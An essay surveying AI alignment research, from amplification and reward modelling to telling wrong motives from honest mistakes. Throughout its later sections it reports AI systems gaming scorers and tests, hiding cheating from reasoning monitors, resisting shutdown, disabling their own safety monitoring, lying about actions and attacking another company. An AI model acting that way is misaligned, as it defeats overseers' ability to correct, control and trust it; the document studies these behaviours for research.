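In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the scheme at OpenAI on five puzzles with exact answers. They wanted to know whether this kind of training would be stable and reasonably efficient without correct answers supplied from outside the loop. They replaced the person with a program that split each question by fixed rules.

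One puzzle uses a table that sends each of 64 items to another item. A typical question is where you end up if you start from item 3 and make four look-ups in a row. The splitting program sends the assistant the question of where two look-ups lead from item 3, and gets back, say, item 17. It then sends the same question for item 17 and gives the result as its own answer. At first the assistant answers at random. But the splitting program can answer questions about two or three look-ups from the table alone, and the assistant learns to copy those answers. The pair can then manage four to seven look-ups, then eight to 15, and eventually as many as 63.

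A real expert's time would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues also trained a second network to predict how the expert would split questions and combine answers. This network, working with the assistant, produced the data from which the assistant learned. They consulted the expert only to train the second network and keep it up to date, which took fairly few requests:

| Puzzle | Requests to the expert |
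|---|---|
| Work out a variable that other variables define | 6,000 |
| Follow a table for many steps | 7,000 |
| Add up all the values that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Find which labelled group a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest path through a network | 24,000 |

The assistant learned all five puzzles. At worst, it learned modestly more slowly than a network that received the correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. The network that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, far too many to get from an expert.

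Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not show whether people can break down interesting real-world questions. The experiments also provide little evidence about motives, since a system that solves puzzles has hardly any opportunity to aim for something else. They did show that a network can learn a task without anyone expressing it as a reward. But the rules for splitting questions and combining answers still specified the task, because they determined every correct answer. If a human expert did the splitting and combining, the specification would lie in that person's judgement.

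### Reward modelling

The same year, DeepMind researchers Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a related plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It trains two systems at once, separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A *reward model* learns from a user's feedback to predict how good the user would consider a result. An agent learns, by trial and error, to act in ways that the reward model scores highly.

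This saves the user a great deal of work. An agent could take weeks of play to learn an Atari game, and the reward model can rate every moment of it, which no person could do. The user also doesn't have to know which of a thousand joystick movements won the game. For tasks too complex to judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggested that agents trained this way could help the user evaluate the next agent. This resembles iterated amplification, except that the helpers improve the user's judgement of results, and the next agent can find its own way to achieve them.

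The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, which seemed reasonable to Leike and colleagues because most humans can do it. It also assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question, but they thought the assumption would hold if the user also asked for an explanation.

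Leike and colleagues defined their goal as agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", while Christiano's definition is about what an AI is trying to do. The assistant that bought apples for somebody who prefers oranges is aligned by Christiano's definition, even though its behaviour did not match the user's intention. The one that brings oranges because it happens to like delivering them has behaved as intended so far, but it is not aligned by Christiano's definition. Leike and colleagues also noted that a more capable agent might be more aligned because it is better at avoiding unsafe situations. For Christiano, that would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because its motive would be the same.

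A definition in terms of behaviour refers to something people can observe, and doesn't require them to decide what "trying" means for a neural network. But this definition covers what the agent would do after any sequence of events, and nobody can test all of those. An agent that behaves well only until it has enough power fails both this definition and Christiano's, and is equally hard to detect under either.

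Leike and colleagues gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. The function rewards the agent only when its history is one of the possible histories in which it avoids the known kinds of unwanted behaviour. The proof is sound, but it defines the reward using a list of good histories that nobody can write. They therefore relied on their first assumption, because a model that learned from enough feedback might approximate the right function.

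Leike and colleagues also wanted the agent to find brilliant solutions like AlphaGo's Move 37 without exploiting bugs in its environment. Brilliant solutions and exploits can both surprise the user and score well. Rewarding an agent for results lets it find such solutions, but also allows the multi-step hacks that MONA was meant to prevent. Leike and colleagues left out whose preferences an agent should serve and when it should disobey.

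### From InstructGPT to published guidelines

OpenAI applied reward modelling to a product in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. The researchers, led by Long Ouyang, wanted a model that followed its users' intentions, both explicit ones, such as having an instruction carried out, and implicit ones, such as getting answers that are true and not toxic.

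To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from the rankings, and the language model learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter less toxic text when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

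These are large gains from a modest amount of human judgement, and they support Leike and colleagues' first assumption for everyday requests. But the contractors usually had to guess what the person who wrote a prompt had wanted, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. "What the user wants" also depended partly on OpenAI's instructions. The contractors were to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluations.

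Companies have since published much longer guidelines. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to consider the person's underlying goals and unstated standards. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, it should report this instead of bypassing a safeguard. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context behind the literal wording, but not to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may offer advice but should not message the colleague itself. When the intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess and state its assumptions, or ask.

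These documents come fairly close to writing down "do what I mean", which the early critics said would not be enough. They can be useful now because language models already understand English and the companies train their models to follow these documents. A request to follow the spirit of an instruction can itself be read narrowly or generously, so the training has to produce the generous reading.

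### What the overseer rewards

Training with an overseer reduces the specification regress. H already understands people, so nobody has to write down what understanding them involves. But the training process receives only H's scores. The regress can come back if the scores reward something other than what H intended, if H can't judge the work, or if the network learns an aim that fits the scores but produces unintended behavior in new situations.

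*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses AI agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In a made-up example, an agent completes its task 50% of the time if it keeps the rule and 90% if it breaks it. The agent earns one point for success and loses one point if it is caught breaking the rule, and the monitor catches 20% of violations. The agent averages 0.5 points if it keeps the rule and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points if it breaks it.

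The trainers could raise the penalty to three points, which reduces the value of breaking the rule to 0.3. But more training can make an agent less safe if it learns to hide its violations. If the monitor then catches only one in 20, the value of breaking the rule rises to 0.75 and the penalty no longer deters the agent.

A helpful person treats a safety rule as evidence of what its author cares about, and would also avoid causing the same harm in ways the rule doesn't mention. Baum argued that this kind of training can instead favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle, and offered this as an explanation of how an AI that appeared to understand its safety instructions could still carry out an unauthorised cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Baum identified which behaviour the reward favours, but whether a particular network learns that behaviour also depends on how the network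 generalises and what it happens to try during training.

The wrong reward can also make an AI harder to oversee. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop writing about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The estimate comes from a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access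 to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as much as before, so the pressure was very probably the cause.

This was one small run that was not part of any production model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. But the pressure had made the model's reasoning worse evidence of its behavior. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating somewhat more.

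### Whether the overseer can judge the work

Iterated amplification was meant to give the overseer better help, so its success depends heavily on whether people can split hard questions into parts that somebody can answer separately. If they can, H doesn't have to read everything. H could look for the biggest risks in a hundred-page design by asking about one small section at a time.

Some mistakes, however, can be seen only by comparing the parts. In the tram example, the copy that forecasts passengers might assume that an old bridge stays open, while the copy that estimates costs assumes that the city will close it and save on repairs. Each answer is reasonable by itself, and H would have to think to ask whether they are consistent. In the toy puzzles, the splitting program could return a question mark when it received inconsistent answers, but inconsistencies were easy to define there.

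Christiano and colleagues supported their optimism with the example of human organisations, which often achieve far more than individuals. They thought copies of an AI would be easier to coordinate than people, because each copy learns only to solve the problem it receives and nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting interests. This is an advantage if the copies are trying to solve the problem. But the scheme is supposed to produce assistants with that motive, so its designers can't assume the motive when they use those assistants to judge their successors.

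Steven Byrnes was much more pessimistic in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the scheme.) He still liked the idea of an agent that follows its overseer's approval, and used a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski to explain why. A machine that maximises the output of its utility function has a reason to edit the function, but not if it uses its present function to judge any plan to edit it. For the same reason, Arthur would not gain by brainwashing Hugh.

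Byrnes saw a difficulty in getting those views into the machine. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and an AI doing important work might need billions or trillions of judgements about its plans. People could not supply that many, so the AI would have to carry a learned substitute for its overseer. He also gave the made-up example of an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and plans to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". An imitation of today's overseer could not evaluate this plan, because today's overseer couldn't either.

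Byrnes did not think Christiano's methods would overcome these problems, and expected AIs built that way to be too weak to matter much. One reader replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open mathematical problem, so arguments that such systems must remain weak may also rule out things AI has already done. This is a fair reason for caution in predicting what AI can't do, but it is weaker support for amplification, because a model's success on a hard problem doesn't show that it succeeded by splitting the problem up.

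The same reader proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer can follow well enough to repeat the experiments. The nanotechnology idea must have come from somewhere, so the AI could lead the overseer to it through simpler ideas. This is close to Leike and colleagues' point about explanations, and it seems the most promising answer where experiments are possible. It would help less with the tram lines, because it might take ten years to learn whether a transport plan had worked.

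### Whether the motive holds in new situations

Leike and colleagues wrote that if people understand the reward function, they know what the agent is optimising for, and so whether its intentions match the user's. Christiano thought this did not follow and, like Soares, pointed to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, but people mostly want things like food, sex and company, which in the past led to many descendants.

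Natural selection is like a training process that rewards reproduction. Before contraception, it would have been hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they wanted sex or descendants, because the two usually went together. Similarly, an overseer would find it hard to tell from an AI's behaviour whether it wants to be helpful or to earn a high score, if the two have always gone together in training.

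Kaj Sotala disputed the comparison in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He called it a technically incorrect shorthand to say that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, and thought it at least misleading to say that humans then failed to pursue it. If anything, he thought, evolution might be weak evidence that an AI would continue to pursue human values. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts reproduction as the measure and argues that humans have done extremely well by it. It also argues that if intelligence often worked against reproduction, there should be traces of intelligent species that died out, such as ruined cities built by ancestors of the elephant, and nobody has found any.

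The argument from human success shows that a mismatch between measure and motive need not end in disaster, at least for a long time. But it is based on success so far, and an operator cares about what the AI will do next. The missing cities are also weak evidence, because very few species have come close to building one. Engineers also have an advantage over evolution, because they can look for a wrong motive and try to correct it. The comparison is best taken as showing that training on a measure doesn't guarantee a motive to pursue it, and it is a poor guide to how often the motive will differ.

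Christiano gave Filan an example closer to machine learning. An AI runs a company's warehouses and is trained on reports, sent back to a data centre, of how well deliveries are going. The AI falsifies the reports once. People notice, correct the record and add an example to the training data that marks the falsification as very bad. Their judgement is correct, but it fits two different lessons. The AI could learn to concentrate on deliveries, or it could learn to stop the correction from reaching the data centre if it ever falsifies the reports again.

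He also described a possibility, which he considered far more speculative, that a network might end up with an unrelated goal, such as making paper clips, and want future networks to share it. It would then have a reason to score well in training, so that training produced more networks like it.

Researchers often use *outer alignment* for the problem of finding an objective that captures what people want, and *inner alignment* for the problem of getting a system to adopt that objective. Christiano found the terms useful mainly for plans that have those two steps, and doubted that people could sort the parts of any given system into one or the other.

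Most of his own work had the fairly modest goal of an AI that is not trying to do the wrong thing. He admitted to Filan that "what Paul wants" has many interpretations and that it was unclear which one he meant, but he was mostly worried about flagrant cases, such as an AI that pushes humans aside. This makes the overseer's job easier, because H's wish not to be overpowered is plain and easy to convey, unlike H's subtle views about tram lines. It helps much less with the warehouse AI, which may already know that people would object and has learned to avoid the correction.

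More training on good behaviour may not change such a motive either. Baum pointed out that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary task training can learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training. It might then explain a rule perfectly when asked but ignore it in the middle of a job.

Christiano doubted that every badly motivated system would hide so well. Some might want to take over the world eventually and behave perfectly until then, but others might just want a good performance review and find a slightly improper way to get one. People could catch and study those. People have caught deployed models cheating on tasks, though Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat.

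## Telling a wrong motive from an honest mistake

Under Christiano's definition, an AI can misunderstand its operator and still be aligned, as long as it is trying to do what the operator wants. When an AI does harm, anyone who uses the definition has to decide whether it tried to do what its operator wanted and failed, or succeeded at something else it was trying to do.

### Where an error becomes a different goal

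Wei Dai raised this problem in early 2018, in the discussion that led to the definition. He imagined an AI that pursues whatever its user wants according to a rule programmers wrote by hand. The rule usually works, but it fails to infer that the user objects to harming simulated minds. This AI seemed to be aligned in Christiano's sense, because it was trying to do what the user wanted and had got one thing wrong. But a rule could also get nearly everything wrong. Dai thought that some errors must be so bad that Christiano would no longer say the AI was trying to do what its user wanted, but he couldn't tell which errors those were.

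Christiano replied that no AI will know everything relevant about people's preferences, so anyone who talks about safe or friendly AI already has some milder standard in mind, and there may be no sharp line between success and failure. His example of an AI that hides a plot because it knows people would object suggests testing whether the AI knows that its operator would object. Dai's AI seems to pass, since its rule never detected the objection. But if the AI has also read enough to predict that its user would be horrified, and the rule doesn't use that prediction, then the AI knows about the objection for every purpose except choosing its goal.

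Vanessa Kosoy later asked Christiano's supporters about *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. If the machine's assumptions about people are wrong, it may infer an entirely wrong goal. Kosoy asked whether it would still count as aligned, and how to distinguish being wrong about the user from pursuing something unrelated. She concluded that alignment in this sense depends on how people interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

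She also described a very easy way to satisfy the definition. Programmers could put a symbol for "true reward" into an AI's beliefs, stipulate that it stands for whatever the user truly wants, and have the AI maximise it. Anything terrible the AI did would then count as an innocent mistake. But unless the programmers also gave it sound assumptions about how the symbol relates to the world, the AI could do anything.

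Rohin Shah answered that the learner Kosoy described was not aligned in Christiano's sense, though he could see that the case was fuzzy. He thought the learner was even more clearly not corrigible, and he expected most cases to be fairly clear to somebody who had all the information. Shah is right that a concept can be useful even if some cases are unclear. But Kosoy's learner and the assistant who bought apples for somebody who prefers oranges both have a false belief about what a person wants, so it would help to know how else they differ.

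### A learner that always serves cake

Consider an invented example. A user is trying to give up cake. Every evening an AI offers them cake or fruit, and they take the cake 80% of the time and regret it. The AI's makers have told it to infer what the user wants from these choices, using the formula

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is how much more the user values cake than fruit. If d is 0, the user is equally likely to choose either, and as d rises, cake becomes more and more likely. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives e^−d = 0.25, so d = ln 4, or about 1.39. This is above zero, so the AI concludes that the user prefers cake and treats the other 20% of evenings as slips. It then serves cake every evening. The evenings when the user managed to resist are the ones it corrects.

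More observations would make this worse, because the AI would become more confident in a wrong answer. After 100 evenings it could be fairly confident that d is within about 0.5 of its estimate, and after 10,000 evenings within about 0.05.

The formula is a simple case of a standard assumption called *Boltzmann rationality*, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a form of noisy optimality. On this assumption, people make random errors, but fewer when more is at stake. Giving in to temptation, however, is not a random error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave the example of somebody who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

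The makers could add a term t for temptation, so that the formula depends on d + t. The choices then show only that d + t is about 1.39. If t is 0, the user prefers cake, as before. If t is 2, d is −0.61, and the AI should serve fruit. Both values of t fit the data equally well.

Other behaviour can help to tell a wrong motive from an honest mistake. Evans and colleagues tested a program on an imaginary person who chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. The program allowed for temptation that grows as a treat gets closer, and it estimated a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. People who saw somebody set off towards the cafe and end up in a doughnut shop on the way also tended to explain it by temptation. But the program could produce this result only because Evans and colleagues had included temptation among the possible explanations.

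Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, gave an example of what happens when a learner leaves out that possibility. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper, while a learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this.

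*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a wrong assumption about how people are irrational hinders inference of their goals more than the irrationality itself. In its simulations, some kinds of irrational behaviour made a person's goals easier to infer when the machine knew which kind it was. Assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless of the kind made inference much worse than the differences between kinds did. Small errors in a model of people need not be so harmful, and in some tests with real human behaviour they led only to small errors in the inferred goal. The cake learner, however, is wrong about the one thing that decides whether d is positive or negative.

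Christiano had stressed this weakness of inverse reinforcement learning. A perfect model of what people do would only reproduce their behavior, including their mistakes. To serve people better than they serve themselves, a machine needs a theory of which actions are mistakes, and Christiano wrote that this theory "isn't an afterthought". The lack of such a theory was also his difficulty with the white-box approach.

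### Whether accepting correction would settle it

Everything the cake learner has done so far fits two explanations. It could be making an error, because it wants to give its user what they want but has a bad theory of people. Or it could have another goal, which is to maximise d, a number that comes out of a formula.

The descriptions imply different behaviour when the user says, "Please stop giving me cake." Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI considers both explanations of the user's behaviour and starts out 90% sure that the user simply likes cake. It thinks someone who likes cake would say this on one evening in 100, while someone trying to give it up would say it on one evening in two. Its confidence that the user likes cake falls to about 15%, so it brings fruit. But if its makers gave it only the original formula, with no way to treat words as evidence, it would keep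 serving cake however often the user asked it to stop.

Christiano had said that an assistant who learned more about H would be a better assistant. This suggests a way to tell a mistake from a wrong motive, though he did not spell it out. The AI has made a mistake if learning more about H would change what it does in the direction H wants. If it could know everything about H and still act the same way, it is trying to do something other than what H wants. By this standard the apple-buying assistant is aligned and the fixed cake learner is not, whatever its programmers had in mind when they wrote the formula. This agrees with Shah's verdict on Kosoy's learner and gives a reason for it.

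Accepting correction is evidence of a good motive, but not proof. An AI that wanted to serve cake, or wanted good ratings, might stop while its user was watching. It might also interpret the correction as narrowly as possible and bring a pie instead. And a well-motivated assistant would sometimes refuse a correction. If the user says on Monday, "Don't let me have cake, even if I beg," and begs on Friday, the assistant has to decide which request reflects what the user wants.

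Behaviour alone also cannot establish what a person values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a *reward function*, meaning what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour for any given values. Someone who always eats cake may love cake and choose well, hate cake and always choose what they like least, or value nothing and act from habit.

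Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the difficulty. They argued that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than explanations like these three, which are about as simple as any. Every explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which the person has the opposite values and the opposite way of acting on them. Observers therefore need assumptions that they can't get from watching the person's behavior. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

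The same result applies when people watch an AI. Anything it does could come from a good aim and poor judgement, or from a different aim pursued well. To tell which, people have to assume something about how AI systems make mistakes, for example that a system that can state a rule correctly has not misunderstood it. They can also look at things besides behaviour, such as how the system was trained and what happens inside it.

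### Models that know they are cheating

At the time of these exchanges, Shah thought that probably no deep-learning system was capable enough for people to talk sensibly about its motivation. By 2025, language models were working on long programming tasks, and researchers could ask them about their own behaviour.

In June of that year, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported on this. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had given models automatically scored programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which a model earned its score without doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that the difference might arise because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one task, o3 had to write a fast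 program. It found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the scorer's timing.

METR asked o3 whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. On one task where o3 cheated very often, adding instructions, such as telling it not to cheat, made almost no difference.

Together, these two findings are strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding. The model could state what the user wanted, and clearer instructions did not help. The answers alone would be weaker evidence, because people can recognize a mistake in hindsight, and asking whether you followed somebody's intentions suggests that you didn't. The answers are stronger evidence if the model also answers yes when asked whether honest solutions followed the user's intentions.

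The rates varied by model and task. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR later found cheating by GPT-5 in 18 of 789 runs on RE-Bench and HCAST, or 2.3%. *EvilGenie*'s own rate was 0.7% on programming problems with unambiguous instructions. It is sensible to use only unambiguous problems, because a shortcut that breaks a clear instruction is better evidence about motive than one that a vague instruction might allow.

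*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested awareness on a larger scale by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. It took 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had cheated, and used another model to classify what the agent had written. In 291 runs (43%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In about 113 others, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. The remaining 40% or so contain no clear evidence that the agent recognised the shortcut as such. Some of those may have been honest mistakes, though an agent can also notice a shortcut without writing that down.

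*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) asks whether models cheat on purpose, and compares them to a child learning the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player must never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A child who knows the rule may still break it now and then. Models that cheated once in these tests almost always cheated again, which the paper takes as a sign of deliberate exploitation. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because a child who had the rule backwards would also break it every time. The better evidence is in the models' written reasoning, where some acknowledged the rules of a game, dismissed the legitimate options and then cheated.

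### The same act with and without permission

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, found that learning to cheat on programming tasks affected more than a model's programming. If the cheating were only a mistaken idea of what programmers want, it should have affected little else. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with the signal that normally means success. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks would work on them.

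At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their own project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs, and the cheating detector it produced was only 65% as effective as one from a normal model. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively about half the time, for example by planning to appear harmless. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

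In another version, the researchers changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This method is called *inoculation prompting*.

The result bears on Kosoy's complaint that alignment depends on how people interpret an algorithm. In both versions the model took much the same actions and earned the same rewards. The versions differed in whether the person giving the task had allowed those actions, and this affected how the model behaved elsewhere. So the distinction between doing what H permits and doing what H would object to seems to have some effect inside the network, rather than being only a label that observers attach afterwards. The researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks that the tricks could beat, so the result does not show how often this happens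 in normal training.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found much the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models learned to cheat, did not rise in runs where they never learned to, and stayed low with inoculation prompts. The paper also describes training a model on synthetic documents to make it believe that cheating is compatible with being aligned. The model stated this belief, kept to it under adversarial questioning and in debate, and described its own cheating more favourably, but it still became misaligned. What a model says it believes about permission may therefore have little to do with what it learns from breaking a rule, which is a reason to be cautious about METR's ten answers too.

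### Instructions that agents read too broadly

Cheating on a scored task is fairly easy to judge, because everybody knows what the score was for. It is harder to judge an agent that reads permission into an instruction that did not give it.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards before deciding that their instructions permitted weakening them, and that one later gave its user a false account of what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following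 instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

The false account is the most worrying detail, since somebody who has honestly misread an instruction has no obvious reason to deny acting on it. But an agent can also give a false account because it lost track of what it did in a long task. Over-persistence, even if benign, is more than a misreading. An agent that cares more about finishing a job than about what its operator would want done along the way has a slightly different aim from doing what H wants, though a much less alarming one than escaping oversight.

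Researchers had already disagreed about a similar case. In experiments by Palisade Research, some models interfered with a mechanism that was going to shut them down before they finished a task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the reasoning of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The behaviour stopped when the team clearly told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority.

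*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It found large differences between models and confirmed that the strength and clarity of the instruction mattered. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put rules meant to apply throughout. One of Palisade's researchers later wrote that they and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda agreed on much, and that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive.

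Clarifying the instruction is a good test of whether a model will defy a clear order, but a poorer test of whether it misunderstood the vague one. A critic of the Google DeepMind account argued that a model may realise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but not find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. In that case, the clearer instruction outweighed a motive rather than correcting a false belief, and the same motive might determine what the model does in another situation.

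Incidents outside the laboratory are even harder to classify. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of AI misbehaviour from public sources, discusses a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing something that conflicts with the user's intent, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten what the user said. The paper instructed its classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It acknowledges that the boundary is blurred, but expects ordinary error to become a less plausible explanation as models improve, at least for some kinds of behaviour. This seems right for simple instructions that a model has shown it understands. But more capable agents also get longer and less familiar tasks, which they can misunderstand in new ways.

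### The genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026), the computer security researchers Schneier and Raghavan proposed measuring the whole gap between request and result. They pointed out that the main benchmarks measure what AI can do, not whether it does what people mean. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Their standard is what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. If you ask a friend for coffee, they won't bring you raw beans or take a cup from a stranger, even though you never told them not to.

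Schneier and Raghavan described two ways an AI can fail. A "Dionysus" genie does the wrong thing because it reads the request too literally, as Dionysus did when he granted King Midas his golden touch. If you ask it to deal with spam calls, it might change your phone number. A "golem" genie does the right thing but disregards the harm it causes along the way, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. They excluded plain incompetence, such as returning the second quarter's figures when someone asked for the third's, and cases in which an outsider tricks the AI.

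They gave no formula but explained how to build and score such a benchmark. Each task would include a tempting option that satisfies the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject. Testers could also give the same request in several contexts where different actions are reasonable. The agent would work in a closed copy of a real system, with real tools it could misuse, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. The score would reflect the agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause, so one database break-in might count for more than 50 clumsy emails. The score would also have to include whether the agent finished the job, since otherwise an agent could score perfectly by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

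Schneier and Raghavan wanted to test each model inside several *harnesses*, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it can act. This would show which restrictions prevent an agent from misbehaving. Comparing harnesses is one of the most useful parts of the proposal because a company can change a harness much more easily than a model's motives.

One reader of Schneier's blog objected that AI systems can tell, or soon will be able to tell, when somebody is testing them. Another doubted that the closed copy would stay closed, citing the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face a few days earlier.

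The coefficient would measure how far an AI departs from what its user meant. People could use it without settling what the AI was trying to do, so it resembles Leike and colleagues' definition of alignment more than Christiano's. Schneier and Raghavan assumed that the AI is trying to comply. An agent that buys a coffee plantation because it misunderstood you would get the same score as one that buys it because it doesn't care what you meant. That score may be all that matters when you're deciding whether to give an agent your credit card, but the cause matters a great deal if you're trying to fix the agent or predict what it will do with more power.

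### Tests that could separate the explanations

A test of motive has to create situations in which an honest mistake and a different aim would lead to different behaviour. One way is to check whether an agent's misreadings only make its job easier, since honest ones should sometimes make it harder. Suppose researchers write 200 instructions that an agent could read too broadly. The broad reading helps the agent finish in half of them and gets in the way in the other half. An agent that is just bad at reading instructions might choose the broad reading 20 times in each half. One that is eager to finish might choose it 35 times when it helps and five times when it gets in the way. These numbers are invented, but a difference like this would be hard to explain as poor comprehension.

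The same method could distinguish eagerness to finish from a wish to avoid oversight, a question OpenAI left open. Researchers could include safeguards that do not slow the agent down. An agent that only wants to finish would have no reason to weaken them. If it weakened them anyway, but left alone other parts of the program that were equally irrelevant to its task, eagerness to finish would be a poor explanation.

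Researchers also need to know what the agent understood at the time. They could show the same situation to a fresh copy of the model that has not yet acted, and ask what the user would think of each option. Including honest options would avoid METR's leading question. If the copy reliably predicts that the user would object, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the agent's behavior, although the agent may still have failed to use what it knew.

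The next step would be to supply the missing information and see whether the assistant also corrects related mistakes. Once an assistant learns that it has misunderstood somebody's diet, it should stop offering pies as well as cake. Some simple agents already fail this kind of test. In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. Researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order. The agent steered around obstacles as skilfully as before, but it had learned to follow its partner and kept doing so even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

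Finally, researchers could vary whether the agent expects anyone to check. Real misunderstandings should be about as common either way. This comparison is the most informative about a dangerous motive but also the easiest to spoil, because a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well in both conditions. Reading its reasoning would help, unless training has taught it to leave the evidence out, as happened in the small run from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report. Evidence from inside the network would be especially valuable, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers only what can be learned from behaviour. But researchers would first have to learn to recognise motives there by studying models whose motives they already know.
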